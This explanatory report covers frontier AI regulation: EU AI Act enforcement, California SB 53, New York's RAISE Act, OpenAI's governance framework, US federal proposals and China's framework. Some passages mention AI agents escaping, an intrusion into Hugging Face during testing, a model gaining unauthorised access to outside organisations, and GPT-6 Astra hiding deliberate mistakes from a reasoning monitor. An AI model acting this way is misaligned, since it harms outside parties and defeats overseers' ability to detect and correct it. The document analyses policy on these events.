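The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises this for limiting outside scrutiny.

Signatories also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, so if the rule covered that incident, an initial report was due by 25 July.

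### Who signed the Code

According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign it at all.

Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but by not signing the Code of Practice it loses an easier way to show that it does. CSET explains that regulators will assume a signatory that follows the Code complies with the Act, while other companies have to prove compliance in their own way. The Code is likely to influence what officials expect from those companies too. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

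### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Eight days later, a regulation on inspections took effect (the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). Inspectors can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. They can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

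So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the safety questions covered how companies keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

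In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

The first serious test of the law concerns AI agents that escaped over the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating both OpenAI, over an incident involving Hugging Face, and Anthropic, over a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

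Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the law does not cover testing in which some of the worst known failures have occurred. The Code commits signatories to managing risk throughout development, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act it is based on. The argument for an exemption is probably weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, than for the internal research model that caused most of the damage.

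The AI Office is also small. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, 38 of them in the AI safety team. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 for that team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The EU also faces political pressure against enforcement. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

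### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights and how it handles risks from internal use. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played.

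Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

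New York's RAISE Act is now similar, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have prohibited any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

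A company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million, or 3% of its turnover. A California penalty of $1 million would be about 0.005% of a $20 billion turnover, so the lawsuit and the publicity may matter more to a company of that size than the penalty itself.

### Following one's own rules or meeting a standard

In California, whether a developer has broken the law may depend on what it promised in its own framework. If two developers release equally dangerous models with the same weak safeguards, one that had promised to wait for stronger safeguards may have broken the law, while one that had promised only to publish its test results may not have.

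Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks makes their promises more credible, but it also makes promising much riskier. The duty can turn a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex into a legal case, although ambiguous wording would still help the company. A developer can also drop a commitment if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, shows how much a developer can change its framework without anyone else's consent.

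Under an outside standard, both companies would have to meet the same requirement, whatever they had promised. The prohibition that New York removed was such a standard, though a vague one, because a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

The EU's rules fall between these two approaches. Companies set their own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, but they have to justify both to a regulator that can test the model and order changes. The Code also sets minimum requirements for the process, so a signatory can't comply by writing an empty framework and following it. How much protection this gives depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject justifications it finds weak.

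### How OpenAI maps its practice onto the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

| Legal requirement | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Name the risks | Covers the Code's four specified risks |
| Set tiers in advance | Three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control |
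| Leave a safety margin | Treats test results as a minimum estimate of ability, and may assume that a model has crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out |
| Accept or reject the risk | Does not release a model whose remaining risk is too high unless more safeguards sufficiently minimise it |
| Report on the model | Writes a Model Report, which also serves as California's transparency report |
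| Assign responsibility | Makes one company responsible in the United States and an Irish one in the EU |

The mapping shows how much discretion the law leaves. The new document sets its bar for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. That is close to California's bar, which also counts serious injuries, and far below that of the older Preparedness Framework. Despite this lower bar for harm, the new document's upper two capability tiers for hacking and biological weapons closely match the old High and Critical levels.

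The document also has gaps compared with the Code. Signatories must set measurable tiers for all four specified risks, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and lists no tiers for it. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain such tiers. The Code lets a company skip a six-monthly update if a model's abilities have not changed, but OpenAI says it will skip one if they have not "materially" changed.

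OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control describes a model that performs like a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. When told to, GPT-6 Astra hid most of its deliberate mistakes from a monitor that read only its reasoning. OpenAI says its tiers may still change substantially, except those for AI self-improvement, so it could revise this one just as its models approach it.

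### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

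The companies therefore have to hire their auditors at least a month before those standards are due. Outside audits could still add a good deal, since most framework reviews so far have required a company's invitation. But the accord gives the government no legal power to block a release if an audit goes badly.

Members of Congress have proposed such a power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

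- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

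A separate Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Penalties for a violation lasting a year could reach about $91 million.

### China's framework

China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the national AI Safety Governance Framework, which is separate from the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory. It covers a much wider range of dangers than most company frameworks, from biased data to weapons and loss of human control. Version 2.0 proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It recommends safeguards to developers, service providers and users, but sets no precise capability level at which a developer must stop.

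Since 2023, binding rules in China have required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The process works much like prior approval, but it focuses mainly on content rather than the severe capabilities that company frameworks track. That focus may change, as ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports that China's economic planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

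### Who should set the limit

The best argument for letting developers set thresholds is that they can update them quickly. The suggested review interval for the EU Code is about two years. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling about every four months, roughly the pace in METR's recent results, it will grow about 64-fold between reviews. A test score written into law could be useless within months, while a company can replace a saturated test as soon as it has a better one.

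Developers also know their models best, and a regulator with a few dozen safety specialists can't repeat all of their work. Public limits wouldn't remove the uncertainty in the underlying estimates either. On biological weapons, for example, a legislator would have the same poor data as a company and would find a mistaken limit harder to correct.

These are good reasons to let companies design tests and choose safeguards, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much danger other people should face. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that defining unacceptable risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. A government could set that limit in terms of harm and require companies to show how their tests relate to it as the tests change.

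*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These results support having outsiders examine the evidence, but not necessarily giving them a veto.

Prior approval is easiest to justify when a mistake can't be undone. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Requiring approval for other releases could do some harm. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, which gives defenders that long to use a new closed model first. A three-month review would cut that time to between one and four months, unless vetted defenders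 could use the model during the review.

Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during testing. The SAFE AI draft, which would put evaluators inside the companies, comes closer to addressing that problem, and so would a reading of the EU Act that covers development. Either approach would need far more technical staff than the AI Office has now, and they would have to be people the companies would also like to hire.
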